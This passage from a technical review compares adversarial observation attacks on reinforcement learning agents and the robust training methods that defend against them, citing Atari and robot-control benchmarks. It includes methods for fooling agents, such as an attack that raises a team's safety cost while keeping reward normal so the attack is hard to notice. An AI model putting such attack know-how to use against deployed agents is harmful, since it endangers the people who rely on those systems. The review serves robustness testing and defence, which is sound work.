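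Besides using different games, the two studies measure the perturbation budget differently: Sun and colleagues use the max norm, while He and colleagues state theirs in the Euclidean norm. He and colleagues also attribute the running time of their FGSM attack to its computing gradients over multiple steps. That attack may therefore have searched more thoroughly than PA-AD's actor, which took a single step when Sun and colleagues attacked ordinary DQNs.

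AAT, the advantage-based adversarial transformer, is He and colleagues' own attack. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes the recent observations, actions and perturbations and outputs the next perturbation. It learns from 40,000 recorded episodes of other attacks, a fifth of them from FGSM and a fifth from random noise. Training steers it towards perturbations with a higher advantage, which is estimated separately and measures how much more damage a perturbation does than is usual in that state.

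AAT's strength depends heavily on the quality of these records. In Qbert, it cut the DQN's score from 17,891 to 237 after learning from episodes in which the recorded attack had removed more than 80% of the return. When it learned from random perturbations that had removed at most half of the return, it cut the score only to 5,021. In Seaquest, AAT trained on the same kind of weak records barely lowered the score, from 2,385 to 2,326.

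He and colleagues say PA-AD did worse because it ignores earlier perturbations. Zhang and colleagues' theory gives a reason to doubt this: against a fixed victim, there is a strongest attacker that needs only the current true state, unless earlier changes remain in the victim's input. Memory may still make a good attack easier to learn. But the deceptive-policy attack did as much damage to the DQN as AAT did in the white-box test, so the Breakout result doesn't show that memory was necessary.

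#### Attacks on teams with safety limits

Other measures of harm can change the ranking again. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams of agents with continuous actions, trained to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. Their MinMax attack alters the observations of some agents and allows for the others' attempts to compensate. It chooses target actions for the compromised agents by solving

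max min Q(s, a_M, a_U + v).

The maximum runs over a_M, the actions of the compromised agents. The minimum runs over v, a limited correction to a_U, the actions that the unaffected agents would normally take. In MinMax-C, Q estimates future safety cost, so the attacker looks for target actions that remain dangerous after the best correction. MinMax-R uses an estimate of future reward instead. PGD then looks for small changes to the observations that bring the compromised agents' actions close to the targets. The first stage does not check whether any permitted perturbation can produce those targets, so, as with the worst-action objective, PGD may be unable to reach them.

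The table gives results for a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, three of them compromised, at a max-norm budget of 0.06. MAPPO-Lag and MACPO are methods for training safe teams. The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks come from Liu and colleagues.

| Attack | MAPPO-Lag reward | MAPPO-Lag cost | MACPO reward | MACPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 618.7 | 0.0 | 526.3 | 66.1 |
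| Random noise | 597.4 | 0.0 | 497.4 | 128.8 |
| Deviation (MAD) | 614.7 | 0.0 | 507.3 | 97.6 |
| Maximum cost | 623.5 | 18.6 | 528.0 | 122.6 |
| Maximum reward | 641.0 | 9.4 | 550.7 | 117.9 |
| MinMax-R | 653.1 | 12.9 | 567.2 | 122.5 |
| MinMax-C | 626.6 | 21.4 | 537.6 | 129.8 |

The deviation attack caused no safety cost for the MAPPO-Lag team, and less than random noise did for the MACPO team. Changing the agents' actions as much as possible was again less effective than steering them towards harm. But for the MACPO team, random noise caused almost as much safety cost as MinMax-C, and the one-point difference is tiny compared with spreads of more than 40. MinMax-C's clearer advantage there is that the team's reward stayed above its normal level, which makes the attack harder to notice.

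Zhu and colleagues also found that a larger budget did not always produce a stronger attack. With two or three compromised agents, both versions of MinMax did the most damage at a budget of around 0.06 and less at some larger ones. A larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation, so an attacker who solved the problem exactly would never do less damage with one. A decline therefore means that either the search failed or the objective no longer tracked the actual damage. Testers can check any objective for such a decline without knowing the strongest attack.

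### What changes when the victim is an agent

Standard tests of image classifiers compare predictions with correct labels, but for an agent the only reference is the action it already prefers. That action may be a mistake, so an attack that changes it may help the agent. In Alien, Sun and colleagues' DQN averaged 1,693 under the SA-RL attack and 1,623 without an attack, a difference of about four standard errors.

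Some errors also lose an agent more reward than others, whereas a standard accuracy test counts every wrong label equally. Images in a test set don't depend on each other, so the strongest attack on each image is also the strongest attack on the whole set. The same isn't true of an episode, because its steps depend on earlier ones.

An exact formula connects these single mistakes to the lost return. Let V(s) and Q(s, a) be the true expected returns under the victim's ordinary policy, without later attacks. Then

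lost return = the expected sum of γᵗ · [ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ] over all steps t,

where sₜ and aₜ are the states and actions that occur under the attack. The formula is a form of the performance difference lemma, which He and colleagues use in their own proofs. To see why it holds, replace Q(sₜ, aₜ) with the reward at step t plus γ · V(sₜ₊₁). The V terms of successive steps then cancel, leaving V(s₀) minus the return under attack.

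For a DQN, V(s) is the true value of the preferred action, so steps where the action stays the same add no damage. In the two-step example, forcing L in the first state does 6 − 5 = 1 of damage and ends the episode. Leaving the first state alone does no damage, and forcing the wrong action in the second does 6. The ordinary values measure the damage correctly once the visited states are known, but a single-step attacker does not look ahead to those states.

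#### Changed actions and lost return

Tests of classifiers usually count changed outputs, but the formula shows why that count can mislead for agents. Suppose two attackers target the same agent in a 1,000-step episode with undiscounted rewards. The first changes the action at 300 steps, each time to one worth 0.01 less than the preferred action. The second changes the action at a single step, to one worth 10 less.

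| Attacker | Actions changed | Value lost per change | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes many near-ties | 300 (30%) | 0.01 | 3 |
| Changes one critical action | 1 (0.1%) | 10 | 10 |

The first attacker changes 300 times as many actions but removes less than a third as much return.

Sun, Liu and colleagues measured the share of actions changed and the average return in Freeway, against a victim that cleans its observations with a diffusion model. At a budget of 15/255, PGD changed 3.2% of the victim's actions and PA-AD changed 10.3%, but the average return was 29.0 under both. The preferred-action attack changed 7.3% of actions, and the return was 29.4. A slight shift of the whole frame changed 22.1% of actions, about as many as SHIFT-O, but the return was 26.8, compared with 21.8 under SHIFT-O.

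The share of changed actions is still somewhat informative. SHIFT-I changed 51.4% of actions and did the most damage. Reporting both this share and the damage helps distinguish an attack that rarely changes the action from one that often changes it to something harmless.

### Are agents easier to fool than classifiers?

A classifier's scores and a DQN's Q-values also come from different training goals. A classifier's cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct label's lead grows, even after that label ranks first. A DQN learns to estimate returns. If two actions have true values of 10.00 and 9.99, a perfect DQN has an action gap of 0.01, and its training loss does not favor a wider one.

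Sun and colleagues argue that this makes ordinary DQNs much more vulnerable to small perturbations. They compared a Pong DQN with a classifier of similar architecture trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each input, they picked a random action or class other than the one the network preferred, then ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network choose it. With perturbations limited to a max norm of 0.005, the attack succeeded on 15% of attempts against the classifier and 100% against the DQN.

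The difference is large, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training goal. A standard CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, about a ninth as many as an Atari observation. If both networks were linear, with slopes of the same average size, the same max-norm budget would therefore move the DQN's outputs about nine times as far. Pong also has six actions, compared with ten classes, and several of those actions move the paddle in the same way. Actions with the same effect should have nearly equal Q-values, so making the agent switch between them should be easy and loses it no points. The 100% success rate measures how often the attack changed the output, so it does not show how many points the agent lost.

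The theoretical argument also depends on how steeply the outputs respond to the input. Suppose that the difference between the top two outputs changes by at most K per unit of max-norm perturbation. A perturbation smaller than

gap / K

then cannot reverse their order. Sun and colleagues assume that K is similar for the two kinds of network. But if a classifier multiplies all its scores by 100, both its gap and its K become 100 times as large and it is no harder to fool. Cross-entropy training makes a classifier more robust only if it widens the gap faster than it steepens the response. One experiment on one game, one image set and one budget can't establish that in general.

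A cleaner comparison would use the same Pong frames for both networks. Researchers could train a second network with cross-entropy to predict the DQN's preferred actions, then attack both with the same solver. The two networks would then have the same inputs, architecture and available actions, and differ only in their training goal.

Sun and colleagues also suggest that DQNs are vulnerable because they are small. The usual DQN has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, while some image classifiers have a hundred layers. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks can be more robust. However, the two networks in the experiment had similar architectures, so the result gives no evidence about the effect of size.

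With a budget of 0.005, PGD could make the Pong DQN take every target action that Sun and colleagues sampled. The Pong budget in the seven-game table was 25 times smaller. This supports the view that the worst-action attack was weak there because the budget was small, not because some actions can never be induced.

### What a fair test must hold fixed

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that earlier methods for training robust agents failed against stronger attacks. A tester can judge an objective's strength only by comparing it with others under the same conditions.

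Attacks should be compared at the same budget, meaning the same norm, perturbation size and share of frames attacked. A timed attack that perturbs a quarter of the frames can do less damage than FGSM on every frame and still be more efficient. The comparison should also cover several budgets, because the ranking can change with the budget, as it does in the three-action example. Testers should avoid budgets so small that every attack fails or so large that every attack reduces the victim to its minimum score.

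The attacks being compared should also use the same number of solver steps and restarts. When Sun and colleagues attacked robustly trained Atari agents, they gave every attack 30 steps of PGD, which is fairer than the setup behind the seven-game table. Equal counts are only a minimum, because a deviation attack that starts at the true observation moves randomly on its first step. It is safest to add steps until the return stops falling.

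The rule for choosing among restarts also matters, because keeping the perturbation with the highest KL divergence favours the harmless peak. Checking the resulting action's Q-value avoids this, but it uses information that the deviation objective was designed not to use. Running every objective with and without the check would separate the check's effect from the objective's.

Besides the network's weights, an attacker may have access to a Q-function, past episodes or millions of frames of practice against the victim. A comparison between PA-AD and FGSM measures the effect of that practice as well as the objective, so a tester should report how much practice each attacker had.

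A comparison of attacks should use the same victim, input format and action set throughout. The robust Atari agents that Zhang and colleagues released receive one frame instead of four. They choose among six actions, or four in Pong, while the full games offer up to 18. Sun and colleagues point out that these restrictions make robust training easier. Scores from these agents are not comparable with scores from the standard set-up, even at the same perturbation budget. Testing several victims per game, trained from different random seeds, would show whether the ranking of attacks depends on the particular network.

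Random seeds affect the attackers too. If repeated training runs of an attacker give normally distributed returns, the best of 50 runs will on average lie about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the best of 30 about 2.0. Choosing from 50 runs instead of 30 therefore gives only a small advantage, but choosing from 50 instead of using a single run gives a large one. Each attack should get the same number of training runs, and the tester should measure the selected attacker's damage on new episodes, because some of its apparent strength in the selection episodes was luck.

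## Training Q-networks against these objectives

An attack objective can also serve as a training signal. A defender who wants a robust Q-network solves one problem inside another:

minimise over the weights: TD loss + κ · Σ max L(s + δ), with each maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The temporal-difference (TD) loss is the standard DQN training error, the sum runs over a batch of recorded states, and κ sets the weight of the robustness term. The inner step attacks the current network, and the outer step adjusts the weights to make that attack less effective. The defender then has to repeat the attack on the updated network. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several of the main methods in this form, each with its own robustness term.

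The choice of L determines what the network becomes robust to. Suppose a defender of the three-action victim penalises only the lead of C, the lowest-ranked action, over A. Training might then remove the third input's effect on every Q-value, so that with a budget of 0.1, C's Q-value can at most equal A's. But shifting the second input by 0.1 still puts B ahead by 0.7, so the victim takes B. A defender who penalised the distance between Q-value vectors would mainly flatten the response to the first input, even though changes to that input never change the action.

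### SA-DQN and the worst margin

Zhang and colleagues built their state-adversarial DQN (SA-DQN) on the margin M, the lead of the best rival over the preferred action a*. The penalty is

R = Σ max( M_max(s), −c ),

where M_max(s) is the largest margin that any permitted perturbation of s produces, and c is a small positive constant. If M_max is negative in every state, no attack within the budget can change an action or reduce the return.

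Once a* leads every rival by at least c on every permitted observation, the penalty is constant and no longer affects the network's weights. Without this floor, training would keep widening the lead even when that made the Q-values less accurate. The penalty can still conflict with the TD loss. In the three-action example with a budget of 0.1, M_max is 0.79. To reduce it to zero, the network must either become about nine times less sensitive to the inputs that separate A from B, or widen the action gap from 0.1 to about 0.9. If the true values of A and B are 1.0 and 0.9, the wider gap is inaccurate, and the TD loss penalizes it.

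The penalty also treats the network's current preferred action as correct. Early in training that action is often wrong, and the penalty could entrench it. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues leave the penalty out for the first 1.5 million steps. They then raise ε gradually from zero over 4 million steps and hold it at its full value for the final 500,000.

### Searching for the worst case or bounding it

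One way to solve the inner problem is to search with PGD. The search finds a permitted observation with a high margin, but another may have an even higher margin, so the result is a lower bound on M_max.

The other way is to calculate an upper bound on M_max with a convex relaxation. The fastest kind, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. At ε = 1/255, a pixel of 0.500 becomes the range from 0.496 to 0.504. Each layer turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs, and the last layer gives a range for every Q-value.

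These ranges tend to be too wide because they don't reflect how outputs move together. Under a max-norm budget of 0.005, A's Q-value in the three-action example stays between 0.91 and 1.09, and B's between 0.83 and 0.97. Because the ranges overlap, they don't rule out B overtaking A. But much of their width comes from the first input, which shifts both Q-values by the same amount. Bounding B's Q-value minus A's directly, as SA-DQN does, shows that the difference never exceeds −0.04, so A always stays ahead.

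Training on an upper bound also guards against combinations of values that no permitted observation produces, which can reduce performance somewhat. But when the bound on the margin is negative, no permitted perturbation can change the action.

### The action certification rate

The action certification rate is the share of steps in the test episodes at which the bound proves that no perturbation within a stated ε can change the agent's action. A rate of zero does not show that an agent is weak, because the bounds may be too loose for a network that was not trained on them. The SA-DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD had a rate of zero in Pong but scored 21 under attack.

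A high rate does not by itself guarantee the return under attack. If the bound certifies every step, the attacked episode and its return are identical to the normal ones for that starting condition. Otherwise, a proof has to follow every action that the attacker might induce. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, that means up to mⁿ episodes (the paper prints nᵐ). For example, a rate of 0.986 over 1,000 steps leaves 14 uncertified steps, which means up to 16,384 episodes if each has two possible actions.

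In policy smoothing, the agent adds random noise to its observations, which makes it possible to certify a minimum expected return for all perturbations up to a certain size. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) reports that this minimum falls rapidly to zero as the permitted size grows, and proposes a training method for deep Q-learning agents that raises it.

### The Atari results of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN against a ten-step PGD attack on the preferred-action cross-entropy, with ε = 1/255. The table lists average scores over 50 episodes, first without the attack and then with it.

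| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0.0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| DQN on attacked frames | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| SA-DQN with bounds | 21.0 → 21.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

For the agents trained with bounds, the certification rates were 1.000 in Pong and Freeway, 0.984 in BankHeist and 0.475 in RoadRunner.

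Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on the agents trained with bounds, using 50 steps of PGD, and the scores did not fall further. The first attack therefore probably had not stopped too early. This test does not cover other objectives, and if the gradients point the wrong way, 50 steps may do no better than 10. It matters most in RoadRunner, where more than half of the actions had no certificate. In Pong and Freeway, the certificates had already ruled out every attack within the budget on the tested episodes.

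The 50-step attack was not run on the agents trained with PGD, which had no certificates, so the BankHeist score of 1,006 comes from a ten-step attack. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports later tests of the released agents. The PGD-trained BankHeist agent scored 966 under PGD at the same budget but only 36 at 3/255. The agent trained with bounds scored 1,209 at 3/255.

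### Why training on attacked frames failed

The agents trained on attacked frames gained no robustness and also played worse without an attack. Behzadan and Munir proposed this training method in 2017. According to Zhang and colleagues, it raised the score under attack in Pong from −21 to −5 in the original tests.

One likely cause is that the attacks spoil the training data. If an attacker perturbs half of the frames during play, the agent makes poor moves and records few examples of good play. In Hopper, for example, a PPO agent trained with attacks at half of all steps reached a return of only 174 when nobody attacked it, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. An SA-DQN agent instead acts on the true observations during training, and perturbed observations are used only to compute the penalty.

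The TD loss is also poorly matched to the attack. An attacked frame in the replay memory trains the network's value for only the recorded action, and the loss has no term for another action's value overtaking that of a*. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes Behzadan and Munir's perturbations as maximising the TD error, so they target the accuracy of the values rather than their order. Stored perturbations also go out of date, because the attacker computed them against earlier weights.

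Zhang and colleagues did not separate these causes. Their PPO comparison was also a weak test of adversarial training in general, because the training attack minimised V(s + δ), which poorly predicts how much the induced action reduces the return.

### Attacks that leave the agent something to learn

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* deals with attacks so strong that the agent no longer receives a useful reward signal. In the paper's example, an agent can recover from a wrong step on open ground, but if it has to cross a narrow bridge while the attacker fully corrupts its observations, more training doesn't help. A fixed perturbation budget can therefore be too large in some states and too small in others.

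The proposed remedy limits the damage an attack may do. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, an attack is permitted at (s, a) only if

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_normal − Q_worst).

Each Q is the value that the best policy for a given condition can reach, where the condition is the attack in question, the strongest attack, or no attack. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest attack, setting α = 0.6 requires that the best policy for the attack in question can still obtain 68.

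These best policies are infeasible to compute for a large task, so the method substitutes a slowly updated copy of the agent and trains a critic to predict the return for each perturbation size. At every step, it evaluates 40 sizes and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws a size at random, mostly from below that limit, and uses an ordinary gradient attack to choose the perturbation's direction.

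The tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions. Agents trained against one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly at that size. Training against random sizes made agents robust to a wider range, but training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns than random sizes did, both without an attack and at every perturbation size tested. These results come from one task with three training seeds, and the method has not been tried on a DQN. It might not help there if the main problem is the mismatch between the TD loss and the attack.

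### Later choices of inner objective

Oikarinen and colleagues introduced RADIAL in 2021. For a DQN, it computes the range of each Q-value under attack and penalises overlap between the current action's range and the ranges of the other actions. Like SA-DQN, it protects the ranking of actions by Q-value.

In 2022, Liang and colleagues introduced WocaR, which trains agents against the return objective. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that WocaR uses the set of actions an attacker can induce in each state. The agent learns a second value function, which estimates its return under the worst of these actions, and tries to keep both this value and the ordinary one high. This accounts for later attacks without training an attacker.

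The same paper describes two methods that do train an attacker. In SA-ATLA, the agent and an attacker that outputs whole observations take turns learning. PA-ATLA replaces this attacker with the more efficient PA-AD. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, such alternating training can produce agents that withstand strong attacks.

#### Bellman infinity-error training

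*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* assumes that a permitted perturbation never turns an observation into one for which a different action is truly best. Under this assumption, the policy that is best without an attacker is also best under attack, so robustness need not reduce normal performance. The assumption is reasonable for perturbations of 1/255, which are too small to move the ball in Pong. It fails in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, where the attacker can show the agent any state.

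If the ideal Q-function is already robust, a trained DQN must be fragile because of its errors. Ordinary training keeps the error small on average, but a Q-function can be nearly exact on average and still have narrow errors scattered so densely that every observation lies within ε of one. The remedy, CAR-DQN, trains on the largest error within the budget:

Σ wᵢ · max | rᵢ + γ · max Q̄(sᵢ′, a′) − Q(sᵢ + δ, aᵢ) |.

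The outer maximum runs over permitted δ, Q̄ is the target network, and the weights wᵢ favour transitions with large worst-case errors.

This inner objective measures deviation in Q-values, which makes it a poor attack objective because a perturbation can shift all the Q-values together without changing their order. As a training objective, it is stricter than necessary but safe. If every Q-value stays within η of its correct value and the true action gap exceeds 2η, the best action keeps the highest Q-value.

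The CAR-DQN paper credits the robustness to measuring error by its maximum, but its ablations only partly support this. In BankHeist, agents trained on the ordinary average error scored 27 under PGD, compared with 1,357 for CAR-DQN. A version that kept the maximum over δ but weighted all transitions in a batch equally still scored 1,316, so most of the gain in that game seems to come from the inner attack. The weighting mattered more in RoadRunner, where equal weights reduced the score under attack from 48,230 to 36,760.

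### Recent scores

At the standard budget of 1/255, these methods are close to the maximum score, and all of them keep 21 points in Pong with interval or other convex bounds. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* therefore also attacks agents trained at 1/255 with larger budgets. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes at 5/255. PGD takes ten steps, and MinBest is the attack of Huang and colleagues.

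| Agent | Pong, PGD | Pong, MinBest | BankHeist, PGD | BankHeist, MinBest | RoadRunner, PGD | RoadRunner, MinBest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | −19.6 | −9.5 | 1,030 | 1,051 | 3,074 | 12,324 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 | 4.9 | 1,093 | 733 | 23,248 | 25,434 |
| WocaR | 20.6 | 20.9 | 1,094 | 1,041 | 6,538 | 15,050 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1,191 | 1,234 | 15,592 | 21,102 |

CAR-DQN leads in Pong and BankHeist, and RADIAL leads in RoadRunner. But both attacks use the preferred-action objective, so the table has no results for attackers who choose the replacement action or plan ahead. The comparison also comes from the CAR-DQN paper, which had to use its own reimplementation of WocaR.

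Other tests are less favourable. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), RADIAL and WocaR agents withstood most of the attacks in Pong, but their scores dropped to between −19 and −21 under others. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) cautions that DQNs trained with such penalties may not reliably withstand new attacks. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, concludes that no defence yet works against all attacks.

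### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A defended network can look robust because its gradients have become useless to the attacker. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) distinguishes gradients that are missing or wrong, those that depend on random numbers drawn at test time, and those that are far too small or too large.

A DQN can have the last problem even without a defence, because the softmax saturates when the action gap is large relative to T. A tester who used only the cross-entropy might then report that the agent is perfectly robust, even though a margin attack could still change its action.

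According to *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, iterated attacks should beat single-step ones, attacks using the defended network's own gradients should beat those transferred from another network, and robustness should vanish as the budget grows. The RADIAL agent's results in Pong may fail the first check. At 5/255, ten-step PGD left it with 21 points, while MinBest, a single-step attack in its original form, left it with 4.9. The solver may be to blame, though, because PGD may have left part of the budget unused if it took steps of ε/10, as in Zhang and colleagues' version.

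Relying on MinBest alone would have been just as misleading. In Freeway, the SA-DQN trained with PGD scored about 21 points under MinBest at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255, but 7.6 under PGD at 5/255.

A defence can also pass the checks and still be weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that adds noise to a classifier's weights. The defence passed five common checks, but when the attacker averaged the gradient over several random draws, the classifier was less robust with the noise than without it. *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* reports that a similar technique protects DQNs, based on FGSM attacks at 1/255 in three games. If the noise stays on during play, that result needs a test with averaged gradients. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports that attacks adapted to the defence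 have broken the defences known to rely on obfuscated gradients.

Misleading gradients in the victim network do not affect certificates, because certificates do not depend on an attacker's search. SA-RL is also unaffected because it never uses the victim's gradients, but PA-AD can fail because its actor follows them.

### Robust against one objective, weak against another

Even without gradient masking, an agent can withstand the attack objective it was trained against and fail against a different one. SA-PPO, the PPO version of SA-DQN, penalises the KL divergence that the MAD attack maximises. The table gives average returns on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, again from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*.

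| Agent | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,622 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| SA-PPO | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 2,531 | 2,316 | 1,239 | 426 | 1,353 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,226 | 4,373 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 |
| CAR-PPO (PGD) | 4,755 | 4,637 | 4,379 | 4,307 | 4,303 |

The MAD attack reduced SA-PPO's return by less than 1%, while PA-AD reduced it by about 80%. SA-RL was the strongest attack against the RADIAL agent, but Robust Sarsa was the strongest against CAR-PPO on Hopper. A tester should therefore report the lowest return over several objectives, including at least one whose attacker learns to minimise return. The same study did not test its DQNs against a learned attacker.

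Defences that clean the input need the same variety of tests. He et al. protected Pong agents with two such defences, a median filter and a diffusion model. Both worked well against FGSM and timed attacks but had serious difficulty with AAT and two other recent attacks.

### What robustness costs

Bound-based training often slightly lowers scores on unperturbed inputs. SA-DQN trained with bounds scored 4 points below the ordinary DQN's 34 in Freeway and about 6% below it in BankHeist. CAR-DQN scored less than one point below the ordinary DQN in Freeway and above it in BankHeist and RoadRunner. Some of that improvement may come from longer training, because the robust agents started from the ordinary one and trained for another 4.5 million steps.

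Solving the inner problem also takes computing time. Ten-step PGD needs ten extra gradient computations per batch, while an efficient relaxation multiplies the computation in a pass through the network by a constant. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, ordinary DQN training took about 15 hours, SA-DQN with a gradient search 40, and SA-DQN with bounds 50. On a newer graphics card, the additional 4.5 million steps took about 27 hours for SA-DQN, 20 for WocaR, 14 for CAR-DQN and 12 for RADIAL.
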